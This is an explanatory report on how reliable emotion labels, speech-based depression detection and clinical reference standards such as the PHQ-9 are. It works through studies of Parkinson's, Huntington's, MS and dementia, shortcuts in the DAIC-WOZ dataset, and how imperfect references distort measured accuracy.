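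The models generally agreed with each other more than the human annotators did. But the majority labels of both groups matched the writers' labels poorly, with kappas between 0 and 0.45 depending on the emotion. In the table below, precision is the share of an annotator's labels that the writer had also chosen, and recall is the share of the writer's labels that the annotator found:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
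|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People similar to the writer | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the writer | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models' labels matched the writers' own more closely than other people's labels did, so machine labels are not always worse than human ones. The models' advantage was in recall, which suggests that they named more emotions rather than judging each one more accurately.

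Models can also repeat one group's misreadings of another. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested models on African American Vernacular English. The better models' labels typically matched those of annotators from outside the group that speaks it more closely than those of annotators from inside it. If outsiders mistake a way of speaking for anger, labels from such a model would preserve the mistake, and several similar models could all produce the same wrong label.

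Keeping only the labels that several models agree on improves the match with human labels a little. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), the majority label of three models matched the human majority for 58.1% of text passages. When all three models agreed, their label matched for 65.8%, so it still differed from the human majority on about a third of those passages.

More models bring little improvement if they make the same mistakes. For a panel of m models,

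variance of the panel's average error = c + (v − c) ÷ m

where v is the average variance of one model's errors and c is the average covariance between two models' errors. Adding models shrinks only the second part. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, applied this to 32 models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their figures imply that c was about a third to two-fifths of v. If c is 0.35 and v is 1, a panel of 32 has an error variance of 0.37, and an unlimited number of similar models would only lower it to 0.35. With unrelated errors, 32 models would have reached 0.03.

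The model panel's answers matched the distribution of human labels about as well as the votes of two to four randomly chosen people would have. The task did not involve emotion, so the equivalent number of people could be different for speech. Researchers can't find that number from how often the models agree with each other, because shared mistakes increase agreement.

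## Do emotion labels tell us anything about a patient's condition?

Screening for illness through emotion depends on three assumptions. A model trained on actors or podcast speakers has to recognise the same emotions in patients. The emotion listeners hear has to reflect the patient's actual state. That state has to differ between people who are ill and people who are having a bad day.

Each step from a model's score to a patient's condition loses information. Suppose the model's sadness scores correlate at 0.6 with the sadness that listeners hear in patients, the sadness they hear correlates at 0.5 with how low the patients feel that day, and feeling low that day correlates at 0.5 with the severity of depression. If nothing else connects the scores with depression, they will correlate with its severity at only 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. A higher correlation would mean that the scores also reflect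 something else related to severity. Slower speech would be useful for screening, but the correlation could also arise because the more severely depressed patients were recorded with a different microphone, which would be no use.

### Emotion models in a spine clinic

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations*, Yeung, He and colleagues (2026) tested three freely available models on 65 speech clips from real consultations in Shenzhen. The clips lasted 5 to 50 seconds and came from 31 patients and 34 relatives, one from each. Up to six trained researchers labelled each one, and 38 clips had neutral as their final label.

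Two of the models gave identical answers and labelled 40 of the 65 recordings correctly (61.5%). The other model labelled 36 correctly. Answering "neutral" every time would have been correct for 38. Going by the published figures, the two matching models correctly labelled 37 of the 38 neutral recordings but only three of the 27 emotional ones.

Yeung and colleagues also report an average accuracy per emotion of 87.2%, which they warn is misleading. This measure scores each of the six categories as a separate yes-or-no question, so a model that labels an angry person neutral is still marked correct on sad, happy, afraid and surprised. A model that always predicted "neutral" would score 86.2%.

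Some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the labels. The median kappa was 0.23, and average agreement was close to zero for fear and surprise. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that worry and pain don't fit neatly into the six categories. They excluded people with psychological illness, so their results show how the models perform on ordinary clinic visitors, not on depressed patients.

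### Illnesses that change the voice

A patient's voice can also change for reasons unrelated to mood. *(Dys)Prosody in Parkinson's Disease* reports that 70% to 90% of people with Parkinson's develop a speech disorder called hypokinetic dysarthria, whose monotonous pitch and loudness can resemble depressed speech. Even patients without dysarthria may speak less expressively. In *Investigating emotions in Parkinson's disease*, 16 such patients said the name "Anna" in a happy, sad or neutral tone, and varied their pitch and loudness less than 16 healthy people did.

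According to *Reformulating Psychological Difficulties in People with Parkinson's Disease*, people with Parkinson's come across as less happy, sociable and friendly because of their way of speaking and reduced facial expression, and carers often misinterpret how they feel. The effect may vary by task. In *Assessment of Prosodic Communicative Efficiency in Parkinson's Disease* (Martens, Van Nuffelen and colleagues, 2011), three professional listeners judged 18 patients and 18 healthy speakers on four uses of tone of voice. When the speakers imitated recordings, the healthy group did significantly better on all of them except emotion.

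Listeners may also hear more sadness in people with vascular dementia, which results from reduced blood flow to the brain. In *Analysis of emotional prosody as a tool for differential diagnosis*, people with and without dementia described the same picture in similar words. Listeners answered "sad" in 8 of 37 responses (22%) to speakers with vascular dementia and 4 of 133 (3%) to healthy speakers. The speakers with vascular dementia may have been sadder, or the disease may have changed their voices. With so few responses, one or two unusual speakers could also explain much of the gap.

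The labelling procedure can itself create differences between patients and healthy people. In *DementiaBank-Emotion*, which covers people with Alzheimer's disease, 16.9% of the patients' labelled utterances were emotional, compared with 5.7% of the healthy volunteers'. But five people labelled each patient utterance, while only three labelled the healthy group's. A tie between neutral and an emotion counted as the emotion. For example, two votes for neutral, two for joy and one for surprise became "joy", but three votes can't split that way.

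The annotators also failed to settle on a label for 137 of the patients' 752 utterances, compared with 9 of the 740 from healthy speakers. The different procedures make this comparison uncertain too, but the unresolved patient utterances were quieter and flatter than the rest, so the annotators probably had fewer vocal cues to judge by. Patients also often laughed to save face when they had trouble expressing themselves, and an annotator who took all laughter for joy would have mislabelled those utterances.

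The annotators' kappa on patient speech was 0.09 before they met to discuss such cases, then 0.31 on the next batch and 0.23 on the one after that.

### Why more listeners would not help

Averaging more ratings does not remove an error that listeners share. Listeners tend to make the same error about an altered voice because they hear the same flatness and have learned to interpret it the same way. A model trained on healthy speakers has probably learned that interpretation from its labels.

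The effect on screening can be large. Suppose a program flags people for depression if their valence score is below 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the scores of people without depression are normally distributed with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The program will wrongly flag 16% of them. If Parkinson's lowers scores by 0.8 without affecting mood, it will wrongly flag 42% of Parkinson's patients who are not depressed. Lowering the cutoff for everyone with Parkinson's would help only partly, because the disease doesn't affect all voices equally. Comparing a patient with her earlier recordings would remove more of the error, as long as the disease had not progressed since then.

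### What speech therapists heard in Huntington's disease

Huntington's is an inherited brain disease that affects movement, thinking and mood. For *Emotional speech markers of psychiatric disturbance in Huntington's disease*, Chenain, Fabre and colleagues (2025) recorded 102 French speakers who carry the gene, some still without symptoms, and 35 healthy people. The participants told a sad, an angry and a happy story, recounted their last 24 hours and described a picture.

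Three speech therapists divided the recordings into 6,965 segments, each with consistent emotional content. They labelled each segment as sad, happy, angry, neutral or other, and rated from 0 to 3 how activated the speaker sounded. They also chose one or more labels from a longer list that included "hopeless", "anxious" and "apathetic". To compile this list, the researchers had asked 96 people who didn't work in health care to read statements from a psychiatric scale for Huntington's and name the emotion in each.

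The therapists' agreement, measured by gamma, averaged 0.76 overall and 0.81 for the basic emotions. These figures come from ten trial recordings outside the main dataset, and individual recordings ranged from about 0.56 to 0.91. Gamma accounts for where the therapists placed segment boundaries as well as which labels they chose. It has no established cutoffs, and its values can't be compared with the kappas for podcast clips. The therapists could also hear which story a person was telling, which would have helped them agree that a segment was sad.

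Neurologists had separately rated the participants' psychiatric symptoms. People who spent more of their speaking time sounding "anxious" or "nervous" scored higher for depression. The labels "sad" and "depressed" did not predict this score, although "depressed" did predict apathy. One possible explanation is that the depression score also includes anxiety. Another is that everyone had to tell a sad story, so a "sad" label may reflect the task more than the speaker.

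These associations may not hold in new patients. A statistical procedure selected the best predictors from a long list of labels, using data from 131 people, and such procedures tend to pick up some chance patterns. Together with age, sex and disease stage, the selected labels explained 32% of the variation in depression scores among those same people.

Groups with similar symptoms can still receive different emotion labels. The therapists heard anger in 10% of the gene carriers' speech and 17% of the healthy group's, although the neurologists rated the two groups about equally irritable. Chenain and colleagues suggest that patients may express less emotion partly because they have difficulty controlling tone and articulation, and partly because of changes in how they process emotion. A program that measured irritability by angry speech would have underestimated the gene carriers' irritability.

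### Why one sad recording is not depression

Even a correct emotion label describes only how a person feels at one moment, but clinicians diagnose depression from symptoms that last at least two weeks, including changes in sleep, appetite and interest as well as mood. A healthy person may sound sad after getting bad news, and someone with depression may sound cheerful on the phone to their daughter.

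Suppose one person in ten is depressed, and depressed people sound sad on 60% of days while other people sound sad on 15%. If a program flags everyone who sounds sad in a single recording, 31% of the people it flags will be depressed. If it records everyone on ten days and flags those who sound sad on at least four, the figure rises to 68%.

This calculation assumes that the days are independent, so it is too optimistic. Some people have naturally flat voices and will sound sad on all ten days. For them, a program would have to look for changes from their usual voice.

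Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity*, tested whether daily changes in a person's speech track symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In the study, 219 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attack recorded a video diary every day for up to 90 days and rated their symptoms the same day. Daily changes in a person's pitch, pitch range, loudness and word length had almost no relation to that day's symptoms, with correlations no larger than 0.04. The result covers only these four simple measurements, and it may not apply to depression or to emotion labels.

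Lombardo and colleagues describe a more encouraging study by Lasse Hansen and colleagues, in which the model rated the speech of patients in remission about as sad as that of healthy people. This would be unlikely if the model had detected only permanent features of the voices of people prone to depression.

### Family caregivers and the emotion in their words

*Using valence and arousal scoring in speech to detect depressive symptoms* (Tsang et al., 2026) studied 116 family caregivers in Hong Kong, 114 of them women. The caregivers answered 12 open questions about family life and completed the Beck Depression Inventory-II (BDI-II), a 21-item questionnaire. Thirty-two of them scored 20 or more, the study's cutoff for high depressive symptoms.

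The study's valence and arousal scores come from the words the caregivers said, not from the sound of their voices. A program transcribed the answers and looked up the words in a dictionary of 5,512 Chinese words that annotators had rated from 1 to 9. The researchers adjusted the scores to account for words such as "not" and "very". About half of the caregivers used fewer than 54 words that were in the dictionary.

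A word's rating may not match the feelings of the person who says it. "Stroke" has a valence of 1.4, one of the most negative scores among the caregivers' words. A woman caring for a husband who has had a stroke will probably use the word whether or not she is depressed.

The two groups did not differ significantly in average valence or arousal. They differed in how irregularly valence changed from word to word and in the number of "high-arousal spikes", which are words above the 95th percentile of the speaker's own arousal scores. About 5% of anyone's words exceed that level, so people who talk more will have more spikes. The measure of irregularity also tends to be higher for longer samples. Both differences may therefore partly reflect how much the caregivers talked.

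The model that So and colleagues highlight had a sensitivity of 0.725, a specificity of 0.563 and an AUC of 0.70. They chose its cutoff by treating a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. Of the people it flagged, 40% had high scores on the questionnaire, compared with 28% of the whole group. In a population where only 10% had high scores, about 16% of the people flagged would have them.

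So and colleagues call their results exploratory. They point out that the sample was small and came from one organisation, that nobody made a clinical diagnosis, and that using tone of voice might have improved the predictions.

Another study of transcripts also shows that sadness is not always the most informative emotion. *Development of depression detection algorithm using text scripts of routine psychiatric interview* found that patients with depression differed from other people most in expressing disgust less often. The program detected 25 of the 26 patients with depression but correctly identified only two of the eight people without it. Its overall accuracy was 79%, compared with 76% for labeling everyone depressed.

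### DAIC-WOZ and the multiple sclerosis study

Much of the research on detecting depression from speech uses DAIC-WOZ (Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz), a set of 189 English interviews with US veterans and members of the public from the Los Angeles area. A person in another room controlled the animated interviewer, "Ellie", by choosing from 191 prompts. Researchers usually count participants as depressed if they scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) calls the dataset small and noisy, and leaves out ten interviews with documented problems such as faulty transcripts.

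In *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis*, Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues (2025) trained models on DAIC-WOZ and tested them on people with multiple sclerosis (MS). MS can slow speech and make it harsh or irregular, so these effects could be mistaken for depression. The 50 patients spoke Swiss German, describing the weather and a memory prompted by the word "grass". Only four had depressive mood, defined as a BDI-II score above 19.

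Some of the models used nothing but valence, arousal and dominance scores from an emotion model trained on podcasts. In the DAIC-WOZ training data, only valence clearly differed between people with and without depression, so the researchers also tried using valence alone. The table gives the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which chance is 50%:

| | DAIC-WOZ test set | DAIC-WOZ test set plus MS patients |
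|---|---|---|
| Valence, arousal and dominance | 73% | 64% |
| Valence only | 79% | 74% |

Gonzalez-Machorro and colleagues conclude that emotion scores transfer well to people with MS, but they report no separate results for the MS patients. The right-hand column combines the 50 MS patients with 44 people from DAIC-WOZ, who account for 13 of the 17 people with depressive mood.

Judging from the published percentages, the models may have missed all four MS patients with depressive mood. With valence alone, the model detected 13 of the 13 depressed people in the DAIC-WOZ test set and 13 of the 17 in the combined set. With all three scores, it detected 11 of 13 and 11 of 17. This inference holds only if the researchers used the same trained models on both sets, and they may have retrained them between tests. In any case, four patients are too few to show whether the method works.

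The study also can't isolate the effect of MS, because the language, recording conditions, speaking tasks and questionnaire all changed as well. It also provides little evidence about impaired speech, since most of the patients had minimal disability.

### Clues in the interviewer's questions

A model can do well on DAIC-WOZ without using anything the participant says. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained text models either on the participants' answers alone or on Ellie's prompts alone. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, later repeated the comparison on other interviews. The table gives F1 scores averaged over depressed and non-depressed participants:

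| | Answers only | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| Word-graph model, 35 interviews (Burdisso and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Longformer, 35 interviews (Burdisso and colleagues) | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Word-graph model, 47 other interviews (Watawana and colleagues) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Longformer, 47 other interviews (Watawana and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.53 |

The prompts are informative because the operator reacted to what participants said. When someone reported a past diagnosis of depression, Ellie asked follow-up questions such as "do you still go to therapy now?" The models learned to use these questions as cues. Longformer scored 0.84 using only the prompts from the second half of the interviews, where most of these questions occur, and 0.60 using only those from the first half.

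The later results suggest that the shortcut is weaker than it first appeared. Watawana and colleagues chose the version of each model that did best on the first 35 interviews, which helps explain why scores fell on the other 47. On those 47, Longformer did better with the participants' answers.

The effect was strongest in a set of Italian interviews with 116 people, where clinicians had made the diagnoses. Longformer scored 0.98 using the interviewers' words and 0.79 using the participants'. The interviewers were supposed to say very little, but they may have spoken differently to people they knew or suspected to be depressed.

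These experiments used transcripts, but a speech model trained on both sides of a conversation could learn the same shortcut. A model that relies on it would be of little use in screening, where the aim is to find people who don't yet have a diagnosis. Researchers can prevent this by removing the interviewer's speech from both the training and the test recordings.

### Clues in the silence

Recordings without the interviewer still contain the sound of the room and the microphone. If a hospital records its patients in a clinic and its healthy volunteers in a laboratory, a model can tell them apart by the background noise. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for signs of this in five widely used datasets by training models on the full recordings, on only the first second, or on the parts where a speech detector found no speech.

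The scores below come from models that used wav2vec 2.0, a general-purpose speech network. They are F1 scores weighted by the size of each group:

| Dataset and task | First second | Full recording | No speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended DAIC-WOZ: depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| TORGO: dysarthria | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| NeuroVoz: Parkinson's | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL: Parkinson's | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
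| UCLASS: place of recording | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The clearest result is for UCLASS, in which every speaker stutters. The models predicted where each recording took place slightly better from the gaps between speech than from the full recordings. The score for TORGO was also higher without speech, but TORGO has only 15 speakers, so the test set probably contained about three.

Although 84% of the depression recordings have no speech in the first second, the experiment can't show how much a better model would rely on background noise, because the models tested had learned little about depression from any part of the recording. Only 66 of the 275 people in this extended version of DAIC-WOZ are depressed, so a model that called nobody depressed would score about 0.66. The models tested scored between 0.66 and 0.75 on full, unprocessed recordings, depending on the type of acoustic measurement.

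The sections without speech may also contain breathing or quiet speech that the detector missed, so a high score there does not prove that a model used the sound of the room or the microphone. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they did not identify the source of the clues. They cite a more extreme case, in which another team detected Alzheimer's with nearly 100% accuracy from silence alone in the Pitt corpus, the source of the recordings in *DementiaBank-Emotion*.

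Recording conditions could distort emotion scores too. In TORGO, one model relied most on measurements related to loudness, which depends partly on how far the speaker is from the microphone. Loudness is also one of the main signs of arousal, so an emotion model might rate a patient as calmer because she sat further away.

### The speaker's ordinary voice

Many features of a voice stay the same whatever the speaker's mood. Yeh and colleagues measured average pitch, pitch range, loudness and word length in all 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews, using only the participants' speech. When they split each participant's speech in two, the measurements from the two halves matched closely, with reliabilities between 0.84 and 0.996.

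The four measurements were highly reliable, but none had a correlation above 0.044 with PHQ-8 scores, so they were not valid measures of depression. The sample was large enough to make a true correlation of 0.20 unlikely, and even that would explain only 4% of the variation in the scores. Part of the measurements' consistency probably came from the speaker's sex and the microphone, which were the same in both halves of an interview.

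Yeh and colleagues tested each measurement separately, so a model that combines many features could still detect depression. The valence scores in the MS study did separate depressed from non-depressed people in DAIC-WOZ. Those scores may reflect voice quality, or even some of the words, neither of which these four measurements capture.

Because a person's voice stays stable across recordings, a test should also exclude any speaker who appears in the training data. Otherwise, a model could recognise a patient's voice or microphone and repeat the label it learned for her.

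## How reliable are the questionnaires and interviews that serve as clinical ground truth?

Developers can train a screening model directly on patients' questionnaire answers or clinicians' diagnoses instead of listeners' emotion labels. Those answers and diagnoses can be wrong too, and the errors can harm both training and testing, because developers often use the same kind of label for both.

### How repeatable and accurate is the PHQ-9?

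Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams introduced the PHQ-9 questionnaire in *The PHQ-9* (2001). Some of their patients filled it in at a clinic and then answered the same questions by telephone within 48 hours. The two scores correlated at 0.84, which is high, although some patients may have remembered their first answers.

A correlation of 0.84 still leaves a lot of uncertainty about one person's score. Among the health plan members Karlin and colleagues studied, PHQ-9 or PHQ-8 scores of this reliability would have a typical error of 6.0 × √(1 − 0.84) = 2.4 points, where 6.0 is the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 18% of members who answered twice would score on one side of the cutoff of 10 the first time and on the other side the second time.

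Researchers test the questionnaire's accuracy by comparing it with a diagnostic interview. In the 2001 study, a score of 10 or more had a sensitivity and specificity of 88% for major depression. Negeri and colleagues pooled data from 44,503 people in 100 studies in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (2021). Sensitivity and specificity were both 85% compared with semi-structured interviews, in which a trained interviewer can ask follow-up questions. Sensitivity was lower in studies that used fully scripted interviews, so the questionnaire's apparent accuracy depends on the type of interview.

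Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 are depressed. With a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, the PHQ-9 would put 220 people at or above the cutoff, and only 85 of them would be depressed. The other 135 are acceptable errors for a screening questionnaire, because a clinician is supposed to assess the people it flags. They are a more serious problem when a researcher labels all 220 people "depressed" and trains a model on them.

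People can also reach the same score in different ways. For example, 18,351 combinations of answers add up to 10. Someone who sleeps badly, feels tired and has a poor appetite nearly every day, and has trouble concentrating on several days, scores 10 without reporting low mood or loss of interest. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least one of those two symptoms. A new parent or someone with a painful illness might answer this way.

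### How often do clinicians agree that someone is depressed?

Diagnoses can be unreliable labels because clinicians often disagree about depression. Before the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5, the current edition of its diagnostic manual, researchers tested the new criteria at academic medical centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier et al., 2013) reports a kappa of 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder, compared with 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder.

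Suppose two clinicians assess the same 100 patients and each diagnoses major depression in 25. By chance, they would both diagnose it in about six of the same patients. With a kappa of 0.28, they both diagnose it in 11 or 12, so the second clinician confirms fewer than half of the first one's diagnoses.

The clinicians in the field trials interviewed patients in their usual way. Agreement is better with the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), which sets out the questions and how to apply the criteria. Lobbestael, Leurgans and Arntz found a kappa of 0.66 for major depression in *Inter-rater reliability of the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-IV Axis I Disorders (SCID I) and Axis II Disorders (SCID II)* (2011). But their second rater listened to a recording of the first interview, so both raters heard identical answers, whereas patients in the field trials could describe themselves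 differently to each clinician.

Diagnoses from ordinary medical care may be less reliable than questionnaires or interviews. *Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Recognizing Mental Disorders* (Yan, Ruan and Jiang, 2022) cites a study of 840 primary care patients in Canada that reported a misdiagnosis rate of 65.9% for major depression. A model trained on medical records would learn from such diagnoses.

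The PHQ-9 is more repeatable than an ordinary clinical diagnosis, but not necessarily more valid. *Estimating Depressive Symptom Class from Voice* gives the example of people who misreport their condition because they fear for their salary or career, and who would probably do the same if asked again.

### Can a recording show what a questionnaire measures?

Even an accurate questionnaire score may be a poor label for a particular recording. Yan and colleagues make this objection to AVEC 2013, a public competition in which teams predicted depression from recordings of people speaking German. The 340 videos showed people reading, singing, talking freely and describing pictures, and each video had one label, the speaker's score on the BDI-II questionnaire.

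Yan and colleagues argue that this labelling makes little sense to a psychiatrist. Many of the questions are about experiences that an observer can't see, and people with depression don't show symptoms all the time. A video of someone cheerfully describing a picture may therefore have the label "severe depression". Yan and colleagues call it nearly invalid to score a person's depression from such a video.

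Depression questionnaires cover sleep and appetite, but a minute of speech about a picture gives no direct information about either, so even a perfect model would often be far from a person's questionnaire score. A model may still predict scores with some accuracy by learning, for example, that people with high scores speak more slowly on average. Because of this mismatch, developers can't treat every recording labeled with a high score as an example of what depression sounds like.

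Yan and colleagues also point out that patients in a clinic have a reason to show their distress, because they want the clinician to understand it. A model trained on clinical interviews may learn how people present depression to a doctor and miss it in a phone call about an insurance claim.

### Checking questionnaire answers against conversations

In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people's PHQ-9 answers were wrong. They used text conversations from Ash, a mental health chatbot whose users had filled in the PHQ-9 before their first chat. For 750 users, they gave the conversation and the questionnaire answers to a language model, Claude Opus 4.8. They asked it to look for evidence on both sides and judge whether the conversation supported the score, pointed to a clearly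 different severity or was inconclusive.

| PHQ-9 severity | Users | Conversation contradicted the score | Same answer to all nine questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (0–4) | 51 | 33.3% | 25.5% |
| Mild (5–9) | 180 | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| Moderate (10–14) | 178 | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Moderately severe (15–19) | 167 | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Severe (20–27) | 174 | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| All | 750 | 10.1% | 7.1% |

Low scorers are the main concern for screening research. The judge found a contradiction for 23% of people below the usual cutoff of 10, compared with 4% of those at or above it. If a voice model flagged someone who had understated their symptoms, the study would count that as a false alarm.

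The 33.3% figure comes from only 17 of 51 people, so the true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 47%. Low scorers also made up a larger share of the audited group than of Ash's users. Weighting each severity band by its share of all 3,953 users in the study lowers the overall rate from 10.1% to about 8%.

The judge was a language model, and Tieleman and colleagues report no comparison of its verdicts with those of clinicians. Understated symptoms were also easier to find than exaggerated ones, because people who open a mental health app tend to write about what is wrong, and few would mention that they slept well. Some of the contradictions may reflect real change, because the questionnaire covers the two weeks before people answered it and the conversations came afterwards. On the other hand, the judge could not detect a wrong answer about something the user never mentioned.

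Giving the same answer to every question can be a sign of carelessness, but a person without symptoms would truthfully answer zero to all nine. Tieleman and colleagues note that identical answers were rarest in the middle of the scale, where their model predicted scores best, and suggest that unreliable answers contributed to its errors elsewhere. But nine identical answers can only add up to 0, 9, 18 or 27, so nobody in the moderate band could have given them. The model's predictions also tended towards the average, which would produce larger errors at the extremes even if every label were correct.

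All the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash and has a commercial interest in estimating depression without questionnaires. The audit is still useful evidence that some scores are wrong, but its exact percentages may not apply to people who did not seek help or to participants in speech studies.

### How an imperfect reference changes a test's score

Suppose one person in ten is depressed, and a voice test has a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%. Researchers judge the test against a questionnaire that is right 85% of the time for both depressed and healthy people. Suppose also that, within each group, the test is equally likely to be wrong whether the questionnaire is right or wrong.

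In a group of 1,000, the results would be:

| | Questionnaire positive | Test also flags | Questionnaire negative | Test clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 depressed people | 85 | 68 | 15 | 3 |
| 900 healthy people | 135 | 27 | 765 | 612 |
| Total | 220 | 95 | 780 | 615 |

The test flags 95 of the 220 people whom the questionnaire calls depressed, so its measured sensitivity is 43%. It clears 615 of the other 780, so its measured specificity is 79%. Sensitivity falls much more than specificity because 135 of the 220 people labeled depressed are healthy, and the test correctly clears most of them.

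In general, let P be the share of questionnaire positives who are really depressed and N the share of questionnaire negatives who are really healthy. Then

measured sensitivity = P × sensitivity + (1 − P) × (1 − specificity)

measured specificity = N × specificity + (1 − N) × (1 − sensitivity)

Here P is 85 ÷ 220 = 0.386 and N is 765 ÷ 780 = 0.981. Both depend on how common depression is, so the same test gets different scores in different groups:

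| Share of people who are depressed | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | Measured sensitivity of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 79% | 23% |
| 10% | 43% | 79% | 39% |
| 25% | 59% | 77% | 65% |
| 50% | 71% | 71% | 85% |

When depression is uncommon, a perfect test has a lower measured sensitivity than the flawed one. The perfect test gives a negative result for every healthy person whom the questionnaire wrongly labeled depressed, and the study counts each of these results as a missed case. The flawed test gives some of these people a positive result by mistake, and the study counts those errors as correct detections.

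Researchers can use the formulas in reverse to estimate a test's true accuracy, but they need to know the questionnaire's accuracy very precisely. For example, with a measured sensitivity of 43%, a measured specificity of 79% and 22% of people positive on the questionnaire, the test's true sensitivity comes out at 80% if the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity are both 85%. It comes out at 64% if they are both 88%, as in the original PHQ-9 study.

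### When the test and the reference make the same mistakes

The speech test's errors are probably related to the questionnaire's. Someone who is exhausted but not depressed may score highly for fatigue and poor sleep, and also speak slowly and quietly. A depressed person who wants to appear well may give reassuring answers in a cheerful voice. Training a model on questionnaire scores makes these shared errors more likely, just as training on listeners' labels can teach it the mistakes listeners share.

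Shared mistakes make a test look better. In the same group of 1,000, the questionnaire wrongly flags 135 healthy people and misses 15 depressed people, while the test wrongly flags 180 and misses 20. The table shows what happens as more of these people are the same, while the test's true sensitivity and specificity remain at 80%:

| False alarms in common | Missed cases in common | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
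|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (unrelated mistakes) | 3 | 43% | 79% |
| 100 | 12 | 80% | 89% |
| 135 (the most possible) | 15 | 98% | 94% |

A perfect test would have a measured sensitivity of 39% and a measured specificity of 98% in this group. Researchers comparing it with the test in the middle row would probably choose the middle-row test, even though it is less accurate.

An imperfect questionnaire or interview can make a model look worse or better than it is. Developers can infer from a questionnaire's unreliability that their model's real accuracy is higher than measured only if the model's mistakes are mostly unrelated to the questionnaire's. There is little reason to expect this when the model was trained and tested on the same questionnaire.

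### Estimating accuracy without a perfect reference

Latent class models estimate the accuracy of several measurements together without assuming that any of them is correct. The model assumes that each person belongs to one of two hidden, or "latent", groups, such as depressed and not depressed, and that each measurement is an imperfect sign of the person's group.

Suppose everyone takes a voice test, the PHQ-9 and a clinical interview, and each gives a positive or negative result. There are eight possible patterns of results. If the three make unrelated mistakes, the share of people who are positive on all three is

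prevalence × (product of the three sensitivities) + (1 − prevalence) × (product of the three false-alarm rates)

where a false-alarm rate is 1 − specificity. Similar equations describe the other seven patterns. There are seven unknowns, namely the prevalence and the sensitivity and specificity of each measurement. The eight shares have to add up to 100%, so they provide seven independent pieces of information, just enough to find the unknowns. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the observed shares.

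The method relies on the idea that unrelated measurements agree only because they detect the same condition. If two of them also share mistakes, the model treats those mistakes as evidence of illness. To see how much this matters, take the voice test and questionnaire from the middle row of the last table, and add an interview that is right 90% of the time and makes unrelated mistakes. In a very large sample, the model would give these estimates:

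| | True value | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of depression | 10% | 20% |
| Voice test: sensitivity, specificity | 80%, 80% | 91%, 90% |
| PHQ-9: sensitivity, specificity | 85%, 85% | 98%, 96% |
| Interview: sensitivity, specificity | 90%, 90% | 45%, 89% |

The interview is the most accurate of the three measures, but the model's estimate of its sensitivity is far below those for the other two. The hidden group in the model is closer to "people who seem tired and low on a questionnaire and in their voice" than to people with depression. The model's estimates also reproduce all eight observed shares exactly, so checking how well the model fits the data would not reveal the problem.

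*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how researchers with only two measurements can estimate the error rates of both by using them in two populations. The populations must have different rates of illness, and each measurement must be equally accurate in both. A speech researcher might use a psychiatric clinic and a general practice, but equal accuracy is doubtful there. The clinic's depressed patients are probably more severely ill and easier to detect, and its other patients may have disorders that are easily mistaken for depression.

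A fourth measurement gives researchers enough information to estimate some shared mistakes, but they still have to assume which measurements share them and how. Albert and Dodd showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (2004) that models with different assumptions about shared mistakes can fit the same data almost equally well but give different estimates of accuracy. Latent class models are most useful for checking how much a conclusion depends on these assumptions, and they can't replace a good reference standard.

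### Kintsugi

The company Kintsugi spent about seven years developing software to detect depression and anxiety from speech. It trained the software on one of the largest collections of speech paired with questionnaire scores, and had begun a trial comparing the software's results with clinical interviews when it ran out of money.

The company's main published evidence was a 2025 study in the *Annals of Family Medicine*. According to Healio's *AI-based biomarker tool may serve as a promising aid for depression screening* (2025), 14,898 people in the United States and Canada answered the question "How was your day?" with at least 25 seconds of speech. The researchers trained the model on 10,442 recordings and tested it on 4,456. Failory's *4 years in limbo* reports a sensitivity of about 71% and a specificity of about 74%. The study used the PHQ-9 as its reference standard, and *Mazur Supplemental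 Materials* (2025) describes a network that was also trained on PHQ-9 scores, so the model could have learned the questionnaire's predictable mistakes.

The software could also recommend further evaluation instead of giving an answer. How a study counts these cases affects its results. Kintsugi's instructions for a later model exclude them from both sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a test flags 57 of 100 depressed people, clears 23 and gives no answer for 20. Excluding those 20 gives a sensitivity of 57 ÷ 80 = 71%, although the test flagged only 57% of the depressed people.

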